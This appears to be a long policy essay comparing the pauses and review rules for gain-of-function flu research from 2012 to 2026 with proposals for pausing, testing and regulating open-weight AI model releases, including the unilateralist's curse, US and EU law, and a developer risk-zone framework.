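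The new policy was due on 2 September 2025. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who advised the NIH on it until August, said the internal arguments were about how much the public would get to see and whether agencies could bypass the rules on national security grounds. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out more than ten months late and made the ban on federal funding lasting. Even then, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), suspended projects would stay paused until the agencies had published detailed rules, due in mid-November, and set up a review body.

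### What a funder can stop

The halts of 2014 and 2025 had force because few laboratories could do this research without public money. The US is the largest funder of influenza research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*. Fouchier works in Rotterdam, outside the legal authority of any American agency, but the 2014 pause held up his proposals even though they had already been approved. He was still hoping to resubmit them when the pause ended three years later.

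A funder can also influence work that it doesn't pay for. Under the 2025 order, a scientist who breaks the rules and the scientist's employer can both lose current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years. Universities that take federal money must report dangerous gain-of-function research that they do with other money, as far as the law allows. A university with hundreds of grants has a strong reason not to risk them for one privately funded experiment.

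A company with no federal grants can ignore all of this. Epstein points out that the president cannot control privately funded research without a law authorizing it. The main law that does apply covers who may possess, use and transfer listed agents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Lipsitch wanted the government to extend the 2014 moratorium to privately funded research, but it never did. The 2025 order required a strategy for private research within 180 days. Fourteen months later, the new policy still left the matter to a working group, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported.

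Other countries can also ignore a US funding pause, unless their scientists want American grants. The researchers' own pause in 2012 did better in this respect because its signatories came from several countries and had agreed to it themselves, but it held only as long as they wanted it to.

AI has no equivalent of the NIH, because private companies and their investors fund nearly all the leading models. A government that cancelled all its AI research grants would hardly delay the next release from OpenAI or Moonshot. A moratorium on open weights would therefore need either a law or the companies' consent, and it would have to work in at least two rival countries.

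### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten developers each have a model whose release would do more harm than good. All ten mean well and test carefully, but each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the release is safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one publishes the weights and causes that harm.

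The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises whenever several people can each do something alone that affects everyone. The most optimistic person ends up deciding for the group, and in a group of ten, that person is probably too optimistic. Economists know a similar effect from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

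"The Unilateralist's Curse" (Bostrom et al.) argues that people in this position should share their evidence and go along with what the group would decide, rather than simply act on their own judgement. If they can't consult each other, they should at least ask themselves why nobody else has acted yet.

In the example, requiring six of the ten developers to support publication would cut the chance of a harmful release from 40 percent to about 3 in a million. The NSABB also voted, so its advice on Fouchier's paper, right or wrong, was not set by the one member most in favor of publication.

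These figures are correct only if the developers make their mistakes independently, which they don't. They use similar tests and read the same research, so if one of them misses a danger, the others are likely to miss it too. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release would be 5 percent, whether they voted or not. The true chance must be between these cases, but its exact value is unknown.

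The unilateralist's curse also doesn't justify giving everyone a veto. If a release would do good, one developer should be able to go ahead when others are too cautious. Requiring unanimous consent leaves the decision to the most pessimistic member of the group. Fouchier and his colleagues raised roughly this objection when they refused to wait for every government to agree.

A pause can help even if some developers stay out of it. If eight of the ten join, only two can still make the mistake, and the chance of a harmful release falls from 40 percent to about 10 percent. But the developers who refuse to join are probably not a random sample. Suppose the two holdouts are less careful and each has a 20 percent chance of making it. The chance of a harmful release is then about 58 percent without a pause and 36 percent if the other eight pause. That is a real improvement, but most of the risk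 came from the two who didn't join.

Commercial motives make this problem worse than the philosophers' version, which can arise even when no one has bad intentions. A company that publishes weights may gain users, reputation and outside developers who build on its model, while other people bear most of the harm if someone misuses it. So the company could judge the danger correctly and still release the model.

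Commercial motives also make restraint harder to interpret. A flu researcher who saw nine colleagues withholding similar results could reasonably wonder whether they knew of a danger. But Anthropic sells access to its best models, so it has a business reason to keep the weights private whether or not they are dangerous. Moonshot therefore can't learn much about the risk from Anthropic's decision not to publish them.

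### OpenAI waits, others don't

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its gpt-oss models to do more safety testing. The worst-case fine-tuning described earlier helped inform its decision to publish the weights in August. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The two companies may have had good reasons to think their models safe, but outsiders had no way to check.

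In both OpenAI's delay and the flu researchers' pause, the people who wanted to go ahead chose to wait and decided for themselves when to stop waiting. But OpenAI waited alone, and its delay could not have kept a similar model off the internet for long, though it learned more about its own model, which was worth a few weeks. This is the case in the value-of-waiting example where a rival releases regardless.

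Özcan and colleagues conclude that release decisions should not depend on each developer's private judgement. They want shared standards with stricter conditions for more capable models, and think that in future some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. They also argue that one serious case of misuse could turn the public against all open models. A developer who cares about openness therefore has a reason to hold back the riskiest releases, and to want its competitors to do the same.

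### American companies and Chinese weights

Anyone planning an American pause now has to account for how many people already use Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report on this use, published on 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives. The chairs found that both start-ups and big companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which cost little, perform well and are easy to adapt. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the programming tool Cursor.

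The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that companies would need years to remove the models from their systems. They want the government to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to strengthen American open models as an alternative.

Excluding a model from federal contracts is the nearest thing in AI to the NIH's power over virologists. The government doesn't fund the developers, but it is a large customer of the companies that use their models, and it could require safety tests as well as an acceptable country of origin. That might persuade some developers to test more. It would do little about misuse, because criminals who download a model don't depend on federal contracts.

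The chairs' second recommendation conflicts with a pause. If the American government wants companies to switch from Chinese to American open models, it needs American developers to keep releasing good ones.

### A pause by law

A statute could bind private companies, which none of the three gain-of-function halts did. The most ambitious current proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would prohibit superintelligent AI and any system with certain traits that the bill treats as warning signs. It would also halt the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for AI. In November Casar said his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize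 Today's AI...* (November 2026). Sanders repeated his call for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December, as Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026).

This would halt research as well as publication. It would also stop hosted models, so it goes far beyond what is needed to deal with open weights. An obvious objection, also found in the Reason headline, is that the definition would cover systems people already use. Tuberculosis researchers faced a similar problem in 2025.

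A law about open weights could be much narrower than the gain-of-function moratorium. It might forbid developers to publish the weights of any model that passes a threshold of dangerous ability, such as helping a novice with biological weapons, until an independent body has tested it. The few companies affected could keep hosting their models in the meantime, whereas a virologist whose project the NIH suspended had no comparable alternative. An unnecessary six-month delay would also be easier to correct than a mistaken release.

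The three halts suggest how to write such a law. A fixed 60 days was too short for the flu researchers to accomplish much, and a pause that lasts until officials finish a policy can go on for years. A better law would name the questions that the tests must answer, pay someone independent to answer them, and let the pause lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. There should be exemptions, but somebody other than the developer should grant them and publish the reasons.

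### Would users simply switch?

The main objection to an American pause is that it would send users to foreign models without reducing the danger. The objection is strong at present because the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison was Chinese. If Congress had banned American open releases in early December 2026, an attacker could still have downloaded that model. Law-abiding companies would have had fewer choices, and some would have moved to models whose developers publish less about their safety tests.

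But the objection applies only to models that have a foreign equivalent. If an American company wanted to publish the weights of a model as good as the best hosted ones, users would have no Chinese substitute for another few months. A sensible threshold would cover that release but exclude models no more capable than those anyone can already download. The regulator would therefore have to raise it as foreign developers caught up.

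One drawback is that a threshold that rises with every foreign release lets the least cautious developer in the world set the standard, which is a form of the unilateralist's curse. Another is that the American companies with the most capable models show little sign of wanting to publish them, so for now the law would mostly forbid releases that nobody was planning. It would therefore impose little burden, and it would provide protection if one of those companies changed its mind, perhaps because it had fallen behind and wanted attention.

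A pause would have to include the Chinese developers to stop the releases now happening. Getting them to join is not obviously hopeless, since only a few are at the frontier, their government could order them to wait, and an engineered pandemic would kill people in China too. Flu researchers managed an international pause in 2012, but they were a few dozen people who knew each other, published in the same journals and often depended on the same funder, and even their pause lasted only a year. Releasing open weights is one way the Chinese companies compete with American ones for customers. Beijing would have little reason to give that up while Washington was urging American developers to publish more.

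## Reviewing the work before it begins

The gain-of-function halts stopped work so that officials could write rules, and most of those rules moved the decision from the finished manuscript to the grant application. In March 2012, the NSABB's members split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's paper, but they agreed that people should deal with dual-use problems early in a project, not after the experiments are over, "let alone when a manuscript is ready for publication". The six dissenters also thought the US urgently needed policies for overseeing such research.

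Reviewers have better options early in a project. By the time the board received the ferret papers, the viruses existed, Fouchier had described his at a conference, and two journals were waiting. A grant reviewer can ask for a safer experiment or stricter containment, or refuse funding, none of which requires censorship. According to Relias Media's *Researchers weigh in on H5N1 research*, a bioethicist and a vaccine expert at Johns Hopkins wanted an international body with expertise in both influenza and biosecurity to do this early review. The US built a national system instead and has rewritten it several times.

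### From a list of pathogens to a description of the danger

The first version came out on 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, and revived advice that the board had given in 2007. As Epstein explains, the policy applied to federally funded projects that used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, and that could reasonably be expected to have one of seven effects, such as easier spread. If such a project met the definition of dual-use research of concern, the funding agency had to weigh its risks and benefits and review a plan for reducing the risks. The agency could refuse to fund the project if the plan wasn't good enough.

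This policy would have flagged the ferret experiments for review, but it might not have stopped them, because the agency that wanted the research also weighed its risks and benefits. The 2013 framework for flu research was stricter. It sent proposals up to the health department and required each one to meet all seven of its conditions.

One of the seven conditions was that the virus could also arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important. If a virus would never appear in nature, it could probably threaten people only through an accident or misuse of the research, so learning how to fight it has little value.

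Another condition was that the results would be broadly shared. In effect, this meant deciding on publication before the experiment began, since the department was not supposed to fund work whose results would be too dangerous to publish. In 2017 the government changed the wording to "responsibly communicated". That allowed for research with restricted results, although there was still no official channel for sharing them.

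### Four projects in seven years

The 2017 framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens replaced the list of viruses with a description of the pathogen an experiment might produce. It covered experiments that could reasonably be expected to produce a pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill, however harmless the starting material was.

Some researchers objected that nobody can know a new pathogen's properties in advance, since otherwise the experiment would be unnecessary. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to finish an experiment to find out whether anyone should have done it. He is right, but forecasting those properties still requires judgement, and the scientist who wants to do the work usually makes the first forecast.

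The framework also had gaps. It exempted vaccine development and the monitoring of natural viruses, whatever the experiments produced. It covered only highly virulent pathogens, so a virus like the one that causes Covid-19, which spreads easily but kills a small share of those infected, might not have qualified for review.

The health department reviewed only four projects under this framework. It approved two in 2018, after asking for changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. It funded a third, submitted in 2019, without the parts that involved enhanced pathogens, and it rejected a fourth in 2024. Four is suspiciously few, given that 63 of 361 biosafety professionals in a survey Epstein cites said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. He concludes that either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review, and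 he finds neither explanation reassuring.

A third possibility is that some scientists chose a safer experiment to avoid the department's review, in which case the framework did more good than the count reflects. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) describes how a committee at the NIH's infectious disease institute decided which proposals needed that review. Scientists whose proposals needed it could go through the review, change or remove the risky part, or submit something else.

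Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. GAO found that the department's agencies told other federal officials how many risky projects they supported and how they reduced the risks, but did not tell the public. It recommended publishing more, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

### A policy that expired before it began

In May 2024 the White House merged the dual-use and pandemic rules into one policy. The new policy removed the exemptions for vaccine work and monitoring, and it extended the stricter review to pathogens that cause only moderately severe disease. Lipsitch and Inglesby supported it because they considered the existing restrictions insufficient, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Epstein thought it was mostly an improvement but could not explain why it dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle. Without that principle, a scientist could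 argue that almost any knowledge might one day help against some pandemic.

The people who would have had to apply the policy were less happy with it. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. They supported the policy's goals, but one said that people in their position "literally don't know how to apply this", and others feared that two universities would read the same rule differently. The participants wanted clearer definitions and practical examples.

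They never had to use the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump issued an order suspending funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requiring officials to revise or replace the policy.

### The policy of July 2026

The replacement, dated 20 July 2026, goes further than any earlier version because it bans some research from federal funding outright. The U.S. Government lists seven outcomes:

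- making a biological agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity to it or weakening a vaccine against it;
- making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it; and
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

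Agencies may not fund research that aims for one of these outcomes, achieves it or has a substantial risk of achieving it, if the consequences for society could be significantly negative. The ferret experiments increased transmissibility in mammals, so agencies probably could not fund them today.

Research that only might have one of these outcomes can still get federal money, after four steps:

1. The scientist decides whether the proposal could fall into either category and signs a statement to that effect.
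2. If it could, the scientist and a review committee at the institution prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The committee has at least five qualified members, none with a conflict of interest.
3. If an agency is considering funding the project, they write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work out of the banned category.
4. A single review body, serving all federal agencies, makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.

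Agencies must send the review body every scientist's statement, including those that deny any risk. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the denials each year. If a project unexpectedly enters the banned category, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

The main penalties come from the 2025 order and include exclusion from federal life-science grants for up to five years. Institutions must also agree that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. "Material" is a term from the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government, so a false statement on a grant application could lead to a lawsuit.

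By contrast, the policy only encourages journals to set up review procedures for risky papers, and suggests that editors "could consider" more stringent review than usual. An agency can bind authors by making precautions about information a condition of their grant. But if *Science* received a privately funded version of Fouchier's paper today, its editor would be as free to publish it under the policy as in 2011.

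### Too loose and too strict

The policy's wording could make controls too loose or too strict. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, has long wanted stricter controls, but he said the ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases.

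The policy could be too strict. It covers any microbe or toxin that can harm a living thing, and it counts economic losses, such as lost trade in a farm product, as harm to society. It might therefore cover a study of how a crop fungus becomes resistant to a fungicide. The professional society ASM (2026) warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer laboratories and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

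The same words can also be too loose. A scientist who thinks the risk is small, or that the consequences would not be "significant", can sign the denial in good faith and avoid the review body. The line between the two categories is also unclear. Research with a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome is banned, while research that "could potentially" have one is allowed after review. The definition of a risk-reduction plan adds to the confusion by ruling out such a plan as a way to allow either kind of research, although the review exists to allow the second.

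The case for the policy is that the old system relied too much on funders' discretion. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, gave three principles for it, as quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*: some research is too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedical research must look out for risks, and people must be accountable for how they assess those risks. The policy improves accountability. Under the old framework, a project could escape review without anyone outside the NIH knowing that review had been considered. Now there will be a signed statement that someone else can check.

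Much depends on how the agencies apply the rules. The policy sets the deadline for their detailed guidance at 120 days in one place (17 November 2026) and 180 days in another (16 January 2027). The review body must also report its recommendations publicly each year. Scientists will get the practical examples that workshop participants asked for in 2024 if the body explains enough of those recommendations. If it publishes only totals, universities will keep guessing how the rules apply, and the cautious ones will probably avoid whole subjects.

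### An exemption for computers

The 2026 policy treats purely computational research very differently and does not prohibit it, even when scientists build models or software or design new forms of biological agents. The exception is work involving an "entity of concern", a term that covers research in certain countries or by certain foreign institutions and people. Once a proposal includes making a designed agent in a laboratory, the ordinary rules apply. The White House science office will also convene a group from several agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

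There are good reasons to exempt computational work. It can't infect the person doing it, and a broad ban would cover harmless work on vaccines and proteins. The policy's definitions are already too vague for laboratory work, and applying them to software would probably make that problem worse.

But the exemption is too wide if the worry is misuse. The same policy directs scientists to consider "informational" risks and counts an information hazard among the possible harms to society. Yet a team could use federal money to train a model that predicts which changes would make a virus more transmissible and to publish the weights, while a colleague who wanted to test one of the predictions in a laboratory might be refused. The laboratory work carries a greater risk of an accident, but publishing the model may give far more people the information.

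The exception for foreign entities doesn't solve this, because the people it keeps out of the project can still download the weights later. A better rule would exempt most computational work but require review before anyone publishes a model trained on the most dangerous pathogen data. The highest of the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels could serve as a starting point.

Others have suggested a check at a later stage. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, joined other executives and scientists in asking Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and keep records. These rules would help whether a dangerous design came from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a scientific paper, but they would do nothing about misuse that needs no DNA, such as hacking.

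### What "early" means for a model

A virologist's work needs review before the experiment, because afterwards the virus exists and can escape. An AI developer can also review a model after training it, by keeping the weights private and testing them for months before deciding whether to publish. The best evidence about what a model can do comes after training, so a review held only at the planning stage would miss it.

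Some decisions can't wait that long, however. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe two of them in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Their guide, published in November, is a joint project of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the company behind GLM 5.3. They advise developers to choose training data carefully, since it can be filtered only before the model learns from it. They also advise estimating how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards than with them. There is evidence that this gap grows with the size of the model, so choosing the size is partly a safety decision.

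The developer should also decide before training whether it intends to publish the weights, and which test results would change that plan. By the end of training, it may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars and promised customers an open model. The people involved will then want to believe that a worrying result comes from a flaw in the test. A rule written before training makes the result harder to dismiss, especially if outsiders can read the rule.

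The plan should stay conditional, because nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do, just as virologists can't predict exactly what a virus will be able to do. A developer in doubt should plan to host the model, since it can still publish the weights later.

After training, the last chance for a useful review is before the weights leave the company. Under the framework, testers should alter the model as an attacker would, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and then measure the most it can do. Outside auditors would also need full access to the weights, because only questioning the model reveals little about what a modified version could do. The developer should repeat the affected tests if it later changes the training data, gives the model new tools or switches from hosting to open release.

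### What the law requires before publication

No law in the EU or the US makes developers get permission before they publish a model's weights. Zhang observes that where governments have acted, they have mostly required companies to disclose how they manage risk.

The EU's AI Act goes furthest. It imposes extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US export rule of January 2025. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and the developer can learn this before training is finished. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

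Tse and colleagues summarise the main duties of such a developer, even one that publishes its weights: evaluating the model, testing it against attack, reporting serious incidents and maintaining cybersecurity. Evaluation and attack testing are useful for open weights because they can happen before publication. Incident reporting and cybersecurity work much less well, because a developer can't report misuse it never hears about, and there is little point in guarding a file against theft once anyone can download it.

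Anyone who modifies a model in a way that significantly changes its abilities or risks takes on the duties of a provider. This rule is sensible for a company that adapts a model for sale, but it will hardly restrain someone who removes a model's safeguards and posts the result anonymously.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The threat of fines may make developers test more carefully. Once the weights are out, though, market restrictions can keep them out of European products but can't stop people in Europe from storing copies.

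In the US, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that it amounts to one in practice. Outsiders can't easily judge this because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

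The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Its 30-day review would be more useful for them than for closed models, because only a review before release can prevent harm from an open-weight model.

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where a national standards committee, TC260, has also issued non-binding guidance. The committee recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, state which uses they prohibit and warn users about the risks.

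### Green, yellow and red

Developers must do more to follow the November framework than to comply with most of these laws. The framework sorts models into three zones by the risk that remains after safeguards.

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even if others modify the model for harm | Publish the weights with proper documentation, and watch for problems |
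| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, admit only vetted users, or host the model while evaluating whether to publish |
| Red | The risk is unacceptable | Suspend the release and evaluate again |

A model should reach the yellow or red zone at a lower level of ability if the developer plans to publish its weights rather than host it. Tse and colleagues give a good reason for this. A hosting company can keep some people out, but publication gives the model to everyone at once, from ordinary users to teams with as much expertise and computing power as the developer. A professional team can also strip the model's safeguards and post a version that anyone can run.

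Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got hosted access, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders a head start, but the Firefox case in October showed that it did not change what the published weights could do.

The framework is serious work, and it is encouraging that a leading open-weight developer helped write it. But it could badly underestimate risk because it bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best hosted ones. A model well below them needs only simplified evaluation and industry self-governance. Hosted models keep improving, so a model "well below" them in 2027 may be more capable than any model was in 2025. The framework's red lines for biology and hacking should catch some of these cases, but only if the simplified tests are good enough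 to show that a model has crossed one.

It also provides no formula for placing a model in a zone. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement about who might use the model, where, what it makes possible and how well society could cope. Any sound method would need judgement, for the same reasons that nobody could agree on the risk of the ferret experiments, but the developer would make that judgement.

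### Checking one's own work

In both fields, the first reviewer is usually whoever wants to do the work. A virologist decides whether her experiment needs scrutiny, and an AI company decides which dangers to test for. This is partly unavoidable, because they know the work best. It becomes a serious problem when nobody else can overrule them or see what they decided.

Biologists' assessments of their own work can be wrong even when no one is lying. Gillum and colleagues cite research showing that high-status scientists often resist safety requirements, and that researchers may ignore rules they consider impractical. A committee at the biologist's own university may find it awkward to contradict someone who brings in large grants, even if no member has a formal conflict of interest.

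The audits in the 2026 policy should help, but probably less than they seem to. Suppose a scientist wrongly denies the risk in one proposal a year, and the review body audits the maximum of a quarter of denials. It then has about a 58 percent chance of examining at least one of her proposals within three years. If auditors spot the problem only half the time, the chance of catching her falls to about 33 percent. These figures are upper limits because the policy allows audits but does not require them.

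Harsh penalties could make up for a low chance of being caught, as they do for tax fraud. But a scientist can also lose funding for failing to recognise that her work has unexpectedly become dangerous. Penalising honest misjudgement mainly encourages people to avoid the subject. The five-year exclusion would be better reserved for people who hide something.

The "independent third-party review body" is less independent than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up, and government officials can sit on it. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and the government must publish their names, which is an improvement on 2012, when the NIH had several roles. But the body only makes a recommendation, and the policy doesn't clearly require the agency to follow it. Under the 2013 framework, a refusal by the health department prevented funding.

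AI developers face even less outside control. Many have published safety policies that commit them to certain precautions if a model has certain capabilities. As Zhang points out, the companies decide for themselves how to evaluate and limit severe risks, and nobody knows whether they would keep these commitments under commercial pressure. There is some evidence that the commitments can matter. Anthropic withheld its first Mythos model from the public because of its cybersecurity capabilities. But Anthropic could still offer the model to selected partners, whereas a company that has built its reputation on open weights has more to lose by withholding them.

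The American review body can audit only some of the statements it receives, because every federal life-science proposal needs one. An outside reviewer of open-weight models would have an easier job in this respect, because very few organisations can train the largest models. With enough staff and computing power, it could test every one of those models before publication. The developer could pay a fixed fee for the testing, as long as it didn't choose the reviewer.

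Small biological models are harder to review this way. Many university groups can afford to train one, and their funders are often the same agencies that now have to check laboratory proposals. Those agencies could make a test before publication a condition of the grant, but the 2026 policy doesn't require them to do so for purely computational work.

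## What happened after the papers and the weights were released

The NSABB made several predictions about the ferret papers in 2012, which can now be checked against 14 years of evidence. The majority expected the findings to help health agencies monitor H5N1, while the minority doubted that surveillance was good enough to use them. Members had also feared that someone would misuse the details, or that more laboratories would take up the work and one of them would have an accident. Open-weight models have a shorter record, but with much more visible harm.

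### A vaccine candidate for Cambodia

In June 2012, the month Fouchier's paper appeared, the CDC launched a public list of genetic changes that might make H5N1 more dangerous, as CIDRAP's *CDC unveils new pandemic preparedness tools* reported. Flu experts had compiled the list from published studies. According to the CDC's *Questions & Answers* on the list, a laboratory that finds several of the changes in one virus should alert the WHO's network of flu laboratories.

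The network soon had a reason to look for such changes. Cambodia had 11 human cases of H5N1 between 2005 and 2012, then 26 in 2013 alone. Schultz-Cherry, Webby and colleagues explain in *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments* (2014) that one of the Cambodian viruses had two of the changes that Kawaoka's team had linked to airborne spread between ferrets. WHO experts decided to make it into a candidate vaccine virus, a safe strain from which manufacturers can make a vaccine, and to prioritize it over candidates for other branches of H5N1. Schultz-Cherry and her colleagues write that without gain-of-function data there would have been no reason to choose that strain.

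This is the clearest documented use of either paper. The witnesses are well informed but have a stake in the matter, since one of them, Robert Webster, sat on the NIH panel that had made the question a research priority. They acknowledge that the experts were already considering a vaccine for this branch, because cases were rising and the older candidates matched the new viruses poorly. The ferret data influenced which vaccine came first, but everyone already knew about the outbreak.

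What the decision achieved is harder to judge. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) argue in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* that the promised benefits of such research had not materialised. They accept that the quick response in Cambodia probably brought a vaccine at least a month closer. But a matched vaccine takes three to six months to produce, which would have been too late to affect the peak of an epidemic. Investigators later concluded that the virus had not spread between people and that the worrying changes had arisen inside patients, not in poultry.

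The experts in this case needed the exact details, so a redacted paper would not have been enough for them. But any system of vetted access would have admitted them first. The case therefore shows that some experts needed the details, but it doesn't show that everyone should have had them.

### Cows

The US Department of Agriculture reported H5N1 in dairy cattle on 25 March 2024. The CDC reported a human case in Texas on 1 April and published its *Technical Update* (2024) the next day. The update compared the patient's virus with known warning signs and found that the virus still looked mostly like one from birds. One change suggested adaptation to mammals, but people had caught viruses with that change before without passing them on. Two existing vaccine candidates matched the virus closely, and the CDC still rated the risk to the public as "low".

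In 2012 the majority had hoped for this kind of check, but it is unclear how much the ferret papers contributed to it. The update cites neither, though a 2018 review, *Back to the Future*, lists both among the studies that the WHO's network uses to assess new viruses quickly. In January 2025, in *The haemagglutinin gene of bovine-origin H5N1 influenza viruses*, Yang, Qureshi and colleagues checked early cattle and goat viruses for changes that previous work had linked to spread between ferrets and found none.

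The warning signs did turn up elsewhere. In December 2024 the CDC examined samples from a severely ill patient in Louisiana and found changes that might help the virus spread, but it still rated the risk of a pandemic as low, according to CIDRAP's *CDC: H5N1 mutations in severely ill patient could boost spread*. The main advantage of a list of warning signs is that checking it is faster than testing a virus directly, which the CDC also does. The agency infected ferrets with the Texas virus to see how ill they became and how well it spread, and finished on 31 May, about two months after the genetic comparison.

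Scientists still disagree about whether the 2012 work helped. In the Los Angeles Times' *Why scientists say we are fighting H5N1 bird flu with one hand tied...* (2024), Imperiale called the two experiments extremely useful for knowing what to watch for. Seema Lakdawala, a virologist at Emory University, said that gain-of-function work on H5N1 a decade earlier "helped us be better prepared". Lipsitch replied that officials needed to know which animals had the virus, which people had been exposed to it and how ill they became, and that he couldn't think of any way such experiments would help them find out. Nicholas Evans, a bioethicist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, thought it nonsense to suggest that this research would have made a material difference when the regulators had shown so little interest in the outbreak.

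Lipsitch also doubts that results from one strain apply to another. Adam and colleagues cite a study that supports him, in which the changes from the ferret experiments did not make a more recent strain of H5N1 transmissible. Troy Sutton, a flu virologist at Pennsylvania State University, gives the best answer to this objection in Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024). He thinks the exact changes matter less than their effect on the virus, and says that laboratories now know where to look and give priority to viruses with changes there.

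If Sutton is right, much of the lasting value lay in the general lesson, and less in the exact method. Imperiale's main example of the benefit is that the experiments showed "that virus can jump", but readers would also have learned that from the redacted papers. The minority's doubts about surveillance also look sound. By Christmas 2024, 891 dairy farms in 16 states had tested positive, and knowing more about the virus in ferrets would have done little to help.

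### Fewer imitators than the board feared

Very few laboratories seem to have done experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Imperiale told Undark that there had been "very, very few examples" of studies that might produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen, and the NIH said in December 2024 that it was funding none. Sutton proposed one in 2018 on H7N9, a bird flu that had killed about 600 people in China. He wanted to find out whether certain changes would help the virus spread between ferrets.

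This is good news, but it doesn't show that the board was wrong to worry. After the papers came out, the US paused funding for such work for three years and then required special review for it. Several virologists told the Los Angeles Times that delays and stigma had driven colleagues away from the field. Without these controls, which were partly a reaction to the papers, there might have been many more imitators. Some work may also have gone uncounted, as the survey of biosafety professionals suggested.

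### What 14 quiet years can prove

Both papers have been available since 2012, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used either to cause harm. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, still considers it a drawback that the work left a published template for making flu spread better between ferrets.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the feared event was unlikely in any given year. Suppose publication created a 1 percent chance of a deliberate pandemic each year. The chance of seeing none in 14 years would be 0.99^14, or about 87 percent. If the yearly chance were only 0.01 percent, the chance of seeing none would be 99.9 percent. Someone who thought in 2012 that the two figures were equally likely should now put the probability of the higher one at about 47 percent, down only slightly from 50. If such a pandemic killed 10 million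 people, though, the higher figure would mean 100,000 expected deaths a year and the lower one 1,000.

The record counts against the most alarming predictions. If the yearly chance of an attack had been 25 percent, the chance of 14 years without one would have been less than 2 percent. But by the usual statistical standard, the record is still compatible with a yearly chance of up to about 19 percent, so ruling out figures that high requires other evidence.

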